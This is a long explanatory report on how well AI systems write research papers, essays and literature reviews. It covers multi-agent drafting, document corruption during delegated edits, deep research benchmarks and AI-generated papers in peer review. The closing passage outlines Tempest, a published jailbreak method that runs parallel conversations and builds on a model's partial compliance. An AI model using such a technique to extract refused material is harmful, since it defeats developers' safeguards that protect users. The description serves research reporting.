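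The first is searching. PaperOrchestra's literature agent made 20 to 30 model calls, and its instructions required the writer to cite at least 90 percent of the papers it had gathered, so a long reference list was almost guaranteed. For CVPR, the single call cited an average of 11.5 works per paper and PaperOrchestra cited 48. By a rough calculation from the published averages, about 10 of the single call's citations and about 16 of PaperOrchestra's also appear in the human paper. PaperOrchestra's 36 or so additional citations therefore include about 6 that the human authors had chosen. The other 30 are not necessarily bad, since two good authors can cite different works on the same point, but some are probably padding.

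Revision also seems to matter a lot. When Song and colleagues compared PaperOrchestra's manuscripts before and after the final revision step, model judges preferred the revised version in 79 to 81 percent of pairs and never preferred the earlier draft. A simulated reviewer's acceptance rate rose by 19 percentage points for CVPR and 22 for ICLR. The rise in acceptance rate is partly circular, because the same reviewing software had supplied the feedback and decided which revisions to keep, so the judges' preferences are better evidence. But a revision loop would presumably help a draft written in a single call as well. Comparing PaperOrchestra with a single call followed by the same loop would show how much the division itself contributes, but Song and colleagues did not test this.

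The level of detail in the researcher's notes also matters. PaperOrchestra received either a general summary of the idea, about 590 words long, or a version of about 1,070 words that included the formulas and definitions. On overall quality, model judges preferred the papers from the longer notes in 43 to 56 percent of pairs and those from the shorter notes in 18 to 24 percent, with the rest tied. The literature sections were about equally good either way. A researcher can therefore improve a draft by writing another page of notes.

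### Two tests that come closer

Zhu and colleagues ran the most direct test of dividing the writing. They tested FS-Researcher, in which one agent searches the web and files notes in folders, and another writes the report from those notes without searching further. They kept the notes the same and changed only how the second agent wrote. A model judge gave the reports an average score of 52.8 when the agent wrote section by section and 47.6 when it wrote the whole report in one go. Writing in one go lowered the score for insight the most, by almost nine points, and the score for following instructions the least.

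Even here, the section-by-section version had advantages besides dividing the topic. The agent checked every section against a checklist, reviewed the finished report and could reopen weak sections any number of times, so some of the five points may come from the checking. The sample may also be small, since Zhu and colleagues say they ran their analyses on ten randomly chosen questions. The only judge was a model.

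In another test, Zhu and colleagues merged the two agents into one that searched and wrote in the same session. The score fell to 42.4, a drop about twice as large. They think that the merged agent started writing before it had read enough, and that its notes and draft had to share the same space. However, the merged agent had only three sessions in total, whereas the normal version had three for research and no limit on writing, so merging the agents may not explain the whole drop.

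More searching improved the reports, with diminishing returns. Going from three to five rounds of research added about 12 sources, and going from five to ten added about 5 or 6. Scores rose on everything except readability, which peaked at five rounds and then fell because the writer packed more technical terms and citations into each paragraph when it had more notes. Zhu and colleagues suggest a separate rephrasing pass to fix this.

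The GEIS study is a second partial test. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to write articles on 20 Wikipedia topics, once directly and once in six stages (request, plan, draft, audit, refine and deliver). A different model gave the staged articles an average score of 82.1 out of 100, against 74.1 for the direct ones. But the staged version could also look things up in a web browser and add pictures and diagrams, so the eight-point difference does not measure the effect of staging alone. Images account for 2.2 of those points.

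Zhang and colleagues then changed only the writing instructions, keeping the same model and stages. They compared the articles with good reference articles and wrote eight new rules to address the recurring weaknesses, including a minimum number of sources, citations beside factual claims, deeper sections and a proper conclusion. The average score, which covered only structure and content, rose from 82.9 to 87.0, and 17 of the 20 articles improved. Nearly all of the gain was in content. Three articles got worse, including one on autonomous agents that lost depth and references, so rules that help thin articles can make good ones worse.

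The study also gives weak evidence that older ways of dividing a topic may no longer help much. STORM scored 51.0 out of 70 on structure and content, while direct writing scored 53.8. The gap is only suggestive, because the scores come from separate comparisons and GEIS's own score on those criteria differed by about a point between them. GPT-5.4 can plan an article internally to some extent, so a procedure that made up for the weaknesses of a 2024 model may mostly get in the way of a newer one.

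### Outlines and length

One would expect an outline to help more with longer texts, which are harder to keep in order. Yifan Song tested this in August 2026 with seven ways of generating long texts, four of which use outlines. The other three are a single request, a single request that tells the model to think step by step, and a draft that the model revises twice in response to its own feedback. The same model wrote all the texts and judged them. The table gives the average scores out of 10 on a scale that covers six qualities of a story, such as coherence and creativity.

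| Method | Outline? | Single chapter | Several chapters | Whole book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperWriter | yes | 6.83 | 6.78 | 5.89 |
| StoryWriter | yes | 6.22 | 5.50 | 5.50 |
| CogWriter | yes | 6.11 | 5.72 | 5.22 |
| Dome | yes | 5.94 | 5.00 | 5.78 |
| Step-by-step request | no | 5.83 | 5.72 | 6.22 |
| Self-revision | no | 5.78 | 5.72 | 5.00 |
| Single request | no | 5.72 | 6.28 | 6.22 |

For a single chapter, all four outline methods beat the three others. SuperWriter, which breaks the text into paragraphs and sets a length for each, did best. For a whole book, the single request and the step-by-step request tied for first, ahead of all four outline methods, and self-revision came last. According to Yifan Song, fixed paragraph lengths help when the main difficulty is reaching a target length, and matter less when it is keeping a long text consistent.

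This is weak evidence, though. Each score is an average of three texts, mostly from novels, and the gaps are small compared with the variation between texts. The methods worked from an existing text rather than a request for a new one. Yifan Song also ran SuperWriter without its revision stage and StoryWriter without its writing agent, so the full versions might do better. On a second scale, the single request already scored highest for single chapters.

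The study is still evidence against the idea that outlines become more valuable as texts get longer. A good outline also didn't guarantee a good text. SuperWriter's outlines were clearly the best, but across all seven methods, outline quality and writing quality were only moderately correlated (0.43 to 0.58). Two rounds of self-revision did not help much, perhaps because the instructions never told the model what to look for.

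### Repetition, contradictions and a lost argument

Dividing a text creates work that a single pass avoids. Two sections may explain the same thing because neither author knew that the other would. They may also contradict each other. In a review of coffee and heart disease, for example, one section might cite a trial's five-year results and another its ten-year follow-up, giving the reader two different answers even though both sections are accurate.

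The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of parts. Any two parts can overlap, so a text with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs to check. Eight parts make 28 pairs, and sixteen make 120. If a person needs five minutes to compare two parts, checking every pair takes 2 hours and 20 minutes for eight parts and 10 hours for sixteen.

Even a small risk of contradiction between any two parts adds up. Suppose each pair of parts has an independent 3 percent chance of contradicting each other, a figure invented for illustration. Eight parts form 28 pairs, so the chance of at least one contradiction is 1 − 0.97^28, or about 57 percent. With sixteen parts it is about 97 percent. In practice, neighboring sections probably conflict more often than distant ones. A good outline reduces the risk by assigning each topic to one section. An attentive reader can also notice conflicts by reading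 straight through, without comparing every pair, if they remember the earlier sections well enough.

Dividing a topic into parts can also leave the text without a connected argument. In an essay, each paragraph builds on what the reader has already accepted, but a model that writes a section in isolation cannot build on the other sections. Each section then tends to introduce its topic from scratch and end with its own conclusion, so the whole may read like several competent short articles on related subjects.

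An early version of LangChain's *Open Deep Research* wrote the sections of a report in parallel. This was fast, but the reports were disjointed because nothing coordinated the agents that wrote them. LangChain's system still searches in parallel, but it now writes the whole report in one call from the collected findings. LangChain advises using several agents only for tasks that are easy to run in parallel.

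*An Agentic Multi-Agent Architecture for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026) reports that splitting a risk assessment among six agents helped, but giving every agent access to one shared record of the whole job helped more. When a single model wrote the full assessment, each section looked fine, but page eight would contradict page three. Before the six agents had a shared record, each passed its output to the next, so the agent that wrote the recommendations could not look back at the client's original details. The developers observed these effects while building the system and say they ran no controlled comparison.

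The two accounts are fairly consistent. In both, writing a section without seeing the rest caused problems, and letting the writer see more helped. This may also be why Zhu and colleagues found an advantage in writing section by section, since their agent wrote the sections in order and could open the outline, the notes and the finished sections at any time.

### Damage during joining and revising

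Joining and revising should repair many of these faults, but both steps give finished text back to a model, which can introduce new ones. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models for this using DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 fields, from accounting and crystallography to fiction and music notation.

The test uses edits that can be undone. For example, the model splits a charity's accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a fresh session, merges them back in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference is damage. Software for each field compares the content and ignores harmless changes, such as writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams. Laban and colleagues ran ten of these round trips in a row, which makes 20 edits.

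The three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) lost or corrupted about 25 percent of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about 50 percent. Damage grew with document length. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91 percent of a 1,000-token document but only 60 percent of a 10,000-token one, which is about the length of a long research paper. Splitting and merging were among the hardest operations, and writing a text in parts relies on both.

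The damage was also hard to see. Most of it came from a few large errors, while many edits were almost perfect, so someone who checks two or three edits may well find nothing wrong. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the best ones mainly altered it. An altered detail, such as a changed number, is harder for an author to notice than a missing paragraph.

Revising a research paper differs from this test in important ways. The edits in DELEGATE-52 rearrange whole documents, while polishing a draft changes less, and PaperOrchestra's revision step takes five to seven model calls in total. The newest models tested date from early 2026. The share that OpenAI's models preserved rose from 15 to 72 percent in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so newer models probably do better still. But *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) also concludes that deep research agents are unreliable when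 they revise a report over several turns.

Keeping a revision only if a reviewer prefers it offers some protection, but the reviewer has to notice the damage. Laban and colleagues found that general-purpose measures of similarity, including a GPT-5.4 judge, often missed changes in meaning that their specialized software caught. They also gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code, and the results got worse by an average of 6 points. The models still rewrote many files by hand, so this does not show whether it would be safer to have them propose small changes for a program to apply. A simple precaution is to compare the versions before and after each pass with software that marks every change, and to check any altered number, name or citation.

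### When to divide and when one pass is enough

Dividing the search is a good idea for almost any topic that needs more reading than one query can cover. The searches don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel, and it does no harm if two of them find the same passage.

Dividing the writing makes sense when the text is longer than a model can write well at once, or when readers will use the parts separately, as in a handbook or a survey organized by method. A little repetition may help readers who start such a text in the middle. It is usually better to write the parts in sequence, so that the model can see the earlier ones, even though this takes longer than writing them in parallel. It is also better to use as few parts as the material allows. Eight sections of 1,000 words contain as much text as sixteen of 500, but have less than a quarter as many pairs of sections to check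 against each other.

A single pass is probably enough for an essay of a few pages that makes one argument from sources the author already has. Everything fits in the context window, and splitting the essay would break up the argument. Extra effort is better spent on fuller notes beforehand and on specific criticism of the draft afterwards, from a person or a second model given clear criteria.

Dividing the work suits some parts of a research paper better than others. The related-work section needs a lot of reading but little knowledge of the results, so a separate agent can research and draft it. The methods, results and conclusion have to use consistent numbers, so it makes sense to write them together, as PaperOrchestra does.

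## How do essays and literature reviews by models compare with those of professionals?

Models write better essays than most students, and general readers often prefer their prose to that of trained writers. But these tests mostly use school assignments or passages of a few hundred words, so they don't show that a model can write a professional essay. Literature reviews are easier to test, since a judge can count the studies a review covers and check its citations. However, blind comparisons with full-length professional reviews are rare, and the benchmarks for deep research systems don't include any human-written reports.

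### Student essays

In the best-known early comparison, *AI, write an essay for me* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023), 111 teachers rated 270 argumentative essays, one by a student and two by different versions of ChatGPT on each of 90 topics. The teachers gave ChatGPT's essays higher marks. ChatGPT also used more abstract nouns than the students and fewer phrases like "I think" that show how sure a writer is. The student essays were a fairly low standard for comparison, though, since the students had posted them on a forum to get help with their writing.

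A small experiment in Estonia shows that such marks may now mean little. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports on 20 exam essays that GPT-4.1 wrote in Estonian. A model judge gave 19 of them full marks and took one point off the other for spelling. Among 764 student essays, one human grader gave full marks seven times and the other twice. But the model judge was lenient, and its average for the students was about four points higher than the human graders' (18.2 against 13.95, out of 27).

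Teachers give marks for correct language, clear structure and a complete answer to the question. They have to read the essay to the end, but a professional essayist's readers can stop whenever they get bored.

### Passages by trained writers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared models with graduates of leading American creative-writing programs. The graduates and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) followed the same detailed instructions to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Then 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages blind. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of 30 of the authors.

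| Question and readers | Win rate of prompted models | Win rate of fine-tuned ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing, trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| Better writing, general readers | 57% | 70% |
| Closer to the author's style, trained writers | 29% | 74% |
| Closer to the author's style, general readers | 51% | 80% |

The win rates in the first column are converted from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report. Each ratio divides the odds that a reader picks the AI passage by the odds that the reader picks the human one. If p is the AI's win rate, the ratio r equals [p/(1 − p)]², so p = √r/(1 + √r). The trained writers' ratio of 0.13 for writing quality therefore means a win rate of about 27 percent, although reading it as simple odds would suggest about one win in nine. The same formula reproduces the win rates that the paper gives for the fine-tuned model.

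General readers hardly agreed about which passage was better written. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the trained writers. Their 57 percent preference for the models' writing probably reflects a mixture of tastes rather than a shared judgment.

Trained writers were less likely to choose a prompted passage when a detection program was more confident that a machine had written it. Clichés explained about a sixth of this effect. The program flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but 3 percent of those from fine-tuned models, so fine-tuning seems to have removed much of what the trained writers disliked. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in majority votes. On writing quality, the gap between expert and general readers shrank from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points after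 fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that a model can produce professional prose over a page or so, even though the models are now old. But the humans were imitating another author's voice, and a model trained on everything that author has published has an advantage at that. The instructions also specified what each passage should contain, while an essayist has to find something to write about.

A New York Times quiz that asked readers to choose between human and AI passages drew a similar objection. SmarterX reports that the writer Ben Mauk called single paragraphs a poor test of literature, which depends on voice and on ideas developed over thousands of words. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read accepts that people modestly prefer the AI versions, but thinks this is largely because people prefer bad art.

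Preferences also depend on what readers already know. A columnist at The Independent found that a group of mostly international students preferred an AI version of one of the columnist's pieces to the original. The students had never heard of Nigel Farage or the other British references in the original, and they had learned that good essays have clear signposts and smooth transitions.

### What the essays argue

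Using a model can change an essay's position as well as its style. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports an experiment in which heavy use of a model led to nearly 70 percent more essays that stayed neutral on the question. Heavy users also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and less on personal experience, than people writing by themselves.

*Argument Collapse* (2026) compares models with published writers. It uses essays from the New York Times feature Room for Debate and from Boston Review forums, in which several named contributors answer the same contested question. A model judge splits each essay into main and supporting arguments and decides which ones overlap. The study concludes that models make public debate less varied. The judge matched human annotators on 93 percent of the broad overlap decisions, but agreed with an author about an essay's stance in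 only 14 of 20 cases, so the findings on overlap are probably more reliable than those on stance.

Rating essays one at a time would miss this problem, because a balanced essay may be good enough to publish on its own. But an editor who asks ten professionals the same question hopes for several different positions, and ten essays from the same model may all take roughly the same one.

### The LessWrong debate

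Many users of LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, expect AI to overtake human experts soon. In March 2025 the blogger nostalgebraist asked them why, if so, nobody wanted to read what models wrote. A blog post only has to be somewhat new or interesting, and models had already learned from huge numbers of them and were strong at math and coding. Yet people hardly ever read model-written posts unless someone was proving a point, and LessWrong's moderators usually removed them. People who valued a model's output wanted a particular fact or judgment from it and did not expect good writing. nostalgebraist suspected that models lacked some ability that more training on math and code would not obviously supply.

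The forum's own rules supported this view. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, from 2025, warned that an essay pasted from a model would not typically meet the site's standards. It asked people who wrote with AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, or half an hour on a 1,500-word essay. A comment on the policy rated some model text about equal to the worst quarter of the site's content, which the forum would also rather not have.

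Several people who replied to nostalgebraist thought the problem lay outside the prose. One argued that a good post starts with noticing something in the world, so models lacked things to say, although nothing in principle stops them from going and looking. This fits the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, where the models did well when someone else had supplied the content. Another commenter blamed training, which makes chat assistants balanced and cautious, whereas good bloggers take sides.

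Others questioned the premise. People read model-written text all day in private chats, and one commenter often preferred it to summaries on the forum. The standard for forum posts also rises as models improve, because readers come to a forum for what they can't get from a model, so the same commenter suggested comparing model writing with human posts from a fixed year, such as 2020. Some readers also want to hear from a particular person, and a better model would not change that.

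The most serious objection came in 2026, when a commenter on *Don't Let LLMs Write for You* argued that readers who dislike AI prose notice the bad examples and mistake the good ones for human writing, so their experience can only confirm their opinion. The commenter compared them to people who were certain they could hear the difference between MP3s and uncompressed music, and who assumed they were listening to the uncompressed file whenever they couldn't. Only a blind test can correct this error.

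Knowing the source also changes how people judge a text. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) describes a study in which people judged AI-assisted creative writing less authentic and less enjoyable even when the content was identical. Some of the hostility to model-written essays is therefore prejudice, but not all of it, since the trained writers in the blind test also disliked the passages that looked most machine-written.

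### Do readers still avoid model-written essays?

The prose of late-2026 models is still easy to recognize, at least for other models. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) finds that the strongest models can tell from a single text whether a person or an AI wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could also tell almost perfectly which of the three biggest labs a text came from.

Writing that seems AI-generated can hurt even an established author. Saunders (2026), in *No One Has Run the AI Studies*, describes how the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann used AI to shorten an essay for the Financial Times. A freelance writer called it the worst AI slop they had seen in a major publication, and a post showing a detector's score of over 70 percent drew 146,000 views. Although the ideas came from a professional, attention shifted to how the essay was written.

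*A small experiment in academic writing* (Poy, October 2026) presents two AI-written texts on Argentine labor history, a subject the historian Poy knows well. Gemini Flash-Lite, a very cheap model, wrote one after a single request for 1,500 words. It had no glaring errors, but Poy found it superficial, bland and sometimes misleading, and expected readers to recognize it as AI-written within seconds. Poy was more curious about how readers would react to the second text, which also contained no human drafting.

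The claim that readers never choose model-written essays has weakened, at least for essays whose ideas come from a person. *New LessWrong editor also an update to our LLM policy* describes the site's 2026 rule that model-written text must go in labeled blocks. The main justification is that when an author writes "I was surprised by this", readers should be able to trust that the author was surprised. In the comments, an author objected, saying that several of their popular posts had relied heavily on a model. The moderators replied that these posts looked fine to them and that their detector wouldn't have flagged them.

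Another commenter used Claude to turn dictated notes into posts and was happy with the results at first. The commenter later reread the posts, found them basically useless to anyone else and rewrote nearly every sentence. The posts lacked explanations that other readers needed, but the commenter hadn't noticed because the prose was fluent and the notes already made sense to them.

No one seems to have run a blind comparison of complete essays by late-2026 models and professional essayists in which each writer chose their own point. The evidence so far suggests that a model can write up a professional's ideas well enough for readers to enjoy them, but there is little sign that readers seek out essays whose ideas also came from a model.

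### OpenScholar's answers and a published review

The strongest result in favor of models comes from OpenScholar, a system released by Akari Asai and colleagues in 2024 that searches 45 million open-access papers and writes cited answers to questions about the research literature. In a blind comparison, 16 scientists judged answers to 108 questions, some written by models and some by other experts, who had spent about an hour on each. They preferred OpenScholar's answers to the experts' 51 percent of the time when it used a small open model, and 70 percent when it used GPT-4o. They preferred GPT-4o without OpenScholar's search only 32 percent of the time, so finding the right papers mattered a great deal.

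An expert with an hour can write a few good paragraphs but can't read as widely as a search system. A published review takes weeks and covers far more ground. OpenScholar therefore shows that a model can outdo a professional at quickly answering a colleague's question, which is useful but much easier than writing a review.

Sollini and colleagues tested six chatbots on whole reviews, using their group's published review of a prostate cancer treatment as the human benchmark. For the writing task, they gave the chatbots the 18 included studies and the human team's finished tables and figures, so the models had little to do except write. Five researchers compared each section with the published version and rated it appropriate if at least 70 percent of it agreed.

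By this standard, no model wrote an appropriate section apart from some titles. Claude did best, with every section partly appropriate, and was the only model to supply a reference list. DeepSeek's main text was 487 words long, compared with 4,252 in the human review. The drafts often left out items that the reporting guidelines for systematic reviews require, even when the prose seemed polished.

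The study has several weaknesses. The raters were not blind, and two of the five had apparently worked on the human review. The drafts were scored on how well they agreed with that review, so a different but equally good one would have lost marks. The paper is also inconsistent in places. It gives the length of Claude's draft as 4,252 words, exactly the same as the human review, but says that all the drafts were much shorter. One chatbot, Grok, found the published review online and presented its table as the answer, which could happen in any test that uses a published review.

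The models improved quickly even during the study. In February 2025, Gemini found none of the 18 studies and invented 30. By April, a newer version found 13 and invented at most one. Purpose-built workflows such as otto-SR have since done much better at searching and extracting data, so the results are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026.

### What the deep research benchmarks find

Benchmarks for deep research systems cover many more topics and show which parts of a report are weak. For *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had specialists turn 50 very difficult exam questions from 13 fields into requests for reports and list what an adequate report on each should contain. A model judge used these lists to score the reports on 101 points, and software checked claims against their sources.

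The five deep research systems scored 7.1 to 7.5 out of 10 for format and style, but only 4.7 to 5.6 for sound analysis and 4.2 to 4.8 for doing what the request asked. Their reports were particularly weak on scope, often failing to make clear what they covered, what they left out and what assumptions lay behind those choices. They also tended to rely on few references.

Web search improved the sourcing but seemed to weaken the argument. With search, Claude Opus 4.5's score for the accuracy of its sourcing rose from 2.3 to 6.9, while its score for analysis fell from 5.7 to 5.1. Han and colleagues suggest that material from many sources can make the question and the structure of the argument less clear. GPT-5.2's analysis score fell only from 6.2 to 6.1, so better models may be less affected.

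In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) measure only coverage, but in much more detail. They start from a Wikipedia article and follow its links to build a tree of related facts. Each of the 144 research requests has around 300 facts to cover, and the tested systems are not given these facts. Breadth measures how many of the main branches a report covers, and depth measures how far it follows a chain of related facts. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two.

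The best of the 16 systems, Claude Opus 5, reached 57 percent (53 for breadth and 62 for depth). Grok 4.5 came second with 51 percent, and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research third with 49. Coverage averaged 54 percent in software development but 29 percent in industrial topics.

These percentages depend heavily on how the benchmark was made. The main version was built with an earlier Claude model, which may have helped Claude Opus 5. When Huang and colleagues had another model, Kimi K2.6, choose the facts and write the requests for ten cases, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 57 to 40 percent, although it still came first. A report can also lose points for omitting facts that a sensible author would leave out, since Wikipedia links are only a rough guide to what belongs in a review.

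A judge without a list of expected facts gives much higher scores. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) used a model to judge reports by four commercial systems on 100 requests. The model gave them 3.2 to 3.8 out of 4 for comprehensiveness, probably because it is hard to notice what a fluent report omits. The cited source fully supported the claim in only 55 to 71 percent of cases. Alibaba's system scored highest on several measures, and some of the researchers work at Alibaba.

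| Benchmark | Coverage or scope | Analysis | Citations | Human-written reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 3.2 to 3.8 out of 4 | 3.0 to 3.4 out of 4 (insight) | 55 to 71% fully supported | none |
| *DEER* | 4.2 to 4.8 out of 10 (meeting the request) | 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10 | 5.9 to 7.0 out of 10 (accuracy of sourcing) | none |
| *DRBench Pro* | 32 to 57% | not measured | not measured | none |

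All three projects used human experts to check the scoring, but none scored human-written reports. In *DEER*, for example, the model judges' scores correlated at 0.73 on average with the experts' scores, close to the 0.81 between two experts. The judges can therefore rank reports fairly well, but their scores do not show how close a system comes to a professional.

### Coverage and judgment

A review can mention every relevant study and still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose 11 small studies of a drug, with 50 patients each, report an improvement of 10 points, and a careful trial with 5,000 patients finds no improvement. A review that describes all 12 studies and concludes that most found a benefit has perfect coverage. The average improvement is about 9 points if every study counts equally, but only about 1 point if the studies are weighted by number of patients (550 × 10 / 5,550).

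A professional might spend most of the review on the large trial and discuss three of the small ones to explain why they were misleading. This review would be much more useful, but it would cover only 4 of the 12 studies, or 33 percent. A coverage score doesn't measure whether there was a good reason to leave out the other eight.

Models have trouble judging the quality of studies because weak studies can match a search query as well as strong ones, and abstracts often do not reveal the weaknesses. Someone who has worked in the field may know that a measurement is unreliable or that a result has failed to replicate, even without reading it in a paper.

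Sollini and colleagues tested one part of this judgment. They gave documents on how to assess a study's risk of bias to a customized version of ChatGPT, then had it assess the 18 studies in their review. It agreed with the human assessment on 10 of them, with a kappa of 0.29, which implies that about 38 percent agreement would be expected by chance. otto-SR later came much closer to the reference judgments, so models can improve at applying a checklist to one study at a time.

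Choosing which studies should decide the answer is harder to turn into a checklist. One could test this by giving a system a set of studies in which many weak results contradict a few strong ones, and scoring only its conclusion. Professionals could take the same test, which would provide the human comparison that the deep research benchmarks lack.

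## Can a paper written by a model pass peer review?

Peer review compares models with researchers, which the deep research benchmarks don't do, because a conference judges a model's paper alongside papers by researchers. Papers by models have passed peer review a few times. In 2025, a paper that software had produced from idea to final PDF scored high enough for acceptance at a conference workshop. The same year, a leading conference accepted a paper that was mostly a model's work. But people chose which papers to submit, and reviewers disagree so often that a single acceptance is weak evidence of the usual quality of a system's papers.

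### How the AI Scientist produces a paper

The best-documented attempt used the AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and its university partners. Yamada and colleagues submitted its papers to reviewers in 2025 and published the results in Nature in March 2026. The system works in four phases.

In the first phase, a language model builds up a list of research ideas on a topic the user supplies. Each idea has a title, a hypothesis and a plan for experiments. The system then searches Semantic Scholar and the web and drops any idea that is too close to published work.

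In the second phase, the system runs experiments entirely on computers. The version the team used for the peer-review test writes its own code and tries many variants in a branching search. At each branch, a model writes a plan and a program, and the software runs the program. If the program crashes, or a model that can read images finds the plots unclear, the system marks the branch as buggy and may try to repair it. Otherwise, it can build on the result. The search starts with a basic working version, tunes its settings, runs the main experiments and ends with ablation studies, which change or remove parts of a method to measure how much each part matters. After each stage, a model picks the best branch to continue from.

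In the third phase, the system uses its notes and plots to fill in a blank conference template section by section, and searches for papers to cite. In the fourth, a model called the Automated Reviewer scores the manuscript according to the NeurIPS guidelines.

### The workshop test

A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, with its own reviewers and a lower standard. The team chose an ICLR 2025 workshop called I Can't Believe It's Not Better, which collects negative results and unexpected failures in deep learning. The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent at the main conference.

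The conference leaders, the workshop organizers and a university ethics board all approved the experiment. The team submitted three of the 43 papers the workshop reviewed. Reviewers knew that some submissions were AI-generated but not which ones, and they could decline to review papers that might be AI-generated. The team had decided in advance to withdraw all three after review, because the field had no standards yet for publishing fully automated research.

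One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6. Its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's average acceptance threshold and, according to Sakana AI (2026), higher than the scores of 55 percent of the human-written papers. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it. The other two papers did not meet the threshold.

The successful paper tested a way to help a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as longer arithmetic expressions. The method penalized large jumps between the network's representations of one symbol and the next. It failed, and the paper's account of a negative result suited this workshop well. Reviewers liked this analysis but wanted tests on more than one type of network and a clearer reason to expect the method to work.

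The team then examined the paper more closely than the reviewers had. It read the code and found that about 57 percent of the test examples had also appeared in the training data, so the test partly measured memorization. Neither of the two reviewers whose comments the team published raised this overlap. The paper also credited the wrong researchers with inventing the type of network it used, and it was unclear about which of the network's representations the penalty applied to. One reviewer's summary named the wrong representation, and another reviewer chose a confidence rating meaning that they had quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

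Yamada and colleagues also judged all three papers by the standard of the main ICLR conference. They concluded that none met it, though one was good enough for a workshop.

### How people chose the three papers

Nobody edited the text or code of the three papers, but people chose which of the system's outputs to keep. At each stage, Yamada and colleagues kept one candidate for each final paper, and they give the numbers in their supplement.

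| Final paper | Ideas generated | Experiment attempts | Write-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization (scored 6, 7 and 6) | 25 | 8 | 24 |
| Mislabeled training data | the same 25 | 6 | 7 |
| Detecting crop pests | 136 | 16 | 6 |

The team first checked whether an idea suited the workshop and whether the system could realistically carry it out. They dropped experiments whose code failed or did not test the hypothesis. Finally, they looked for write-ups with working citations, no missing figures and the right length. For the pest paper, they also picked real-world datasets and told the system to favor practical topics.

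The filtering saved money without changing the papers, so it doesn't undermine the claim that a machine can produce an acceptable paper. But we can't tell from the reviews how often a machine does so, because the system wrote 37 manuscripts to get three submissions and reviewers never saw the other 34. Human authors abandon weak drafts too, but here experienced machine-learning researchers chose what to submit, and checking that the code tests the hypothesis, as they did, is a large part of a supervisor's job.

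### What one success in three can show

If three ordinary papers each had a 70 percent chance of acceptance, independently, an average of 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 would get in. The chance that none would is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, and the chance that exactly one would is 3 × 0.7 × 0.3², or 18.9 percent. Three ordinary papers would therefore do no better than the AI Scientist about 22 percent of the time.

The same calculation works for other acceptance chances:

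| Chance per paper | No acceptances | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 24% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 33% | 30% | 44% | 22% | 4% |
| 70% | 3% | 19% | 44% | 34% |

A system whose papers each have a 10 percent chance of being accepted is slightly more likely to get exactly one acceptance than a system whose papers match the average human submission. The test therefore cannot distinguish a poor system from an ordinary one. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true acceptance chance runs from about 1 to 91 percent.

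The one acceptance in this test is enough to show that a fully generated paper can pass, even when reviewers know that some submissions come from a machine. Estimating a success rate would take far more papers. Even with 10 acceptances out of 30, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 17 to 53 percent, and reviewing 30 extra papers would have been a heavy burden on volunteers at a workshop that reviewed 43.

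### Do newer models write better papers?

Yamada and colleagues also ran the AI Scientist with language models released between 2023 and 2025. Papers from newer models scored higher, and release date explained about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). Running more experiments per paper raised scores too. With recent models, the average paper scored close to the borderline for acceptance at a workshop.

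All of these scores came from the Automated Reviewer, which runs on a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini. Scores could rise partly because newer models write in a way that language models rate highly. The team itself read papers from four models and agreed with the Automated Reviewer that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were the best, but those models all date from around 2024, so this is only a weak check on the trend over time.

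Human graders can be much harsher than automated ones. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated research system and includes 282 expert reviews of 140 of its papers. The experts gave markedly lower ratings than an automated reviewer did. The agents' papers in the NeurIPS experiment by Kirgis and colleagues also failed with human graders. Better models would probably write better papers, but these scores are a poor guide to how fast human reviewers would notice the improvement.

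### Zochi at ACL 2025

A main conference is a much harder test. The 2025 Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing, received over 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, or about 20 percent (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2025). One of the accepted papers came from Zochi, a research agent built by the company Intology.

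The paper presents Tempest, a method for jailbreaking, which means getting a language model to produce material that its developer trained it to refuse. Tempest runs several conversations with the model at once and builds on any reply in which the model partly complies. According to Intology's *zochi publishes a paper*, Tempest succeeded every time against GPT-3.5 and 97 percent of the time against GPT-4. The ACL reviewer who summed up the reviews gave the paper a 4, which Intology puts in the top 8.2 percent of submissions.

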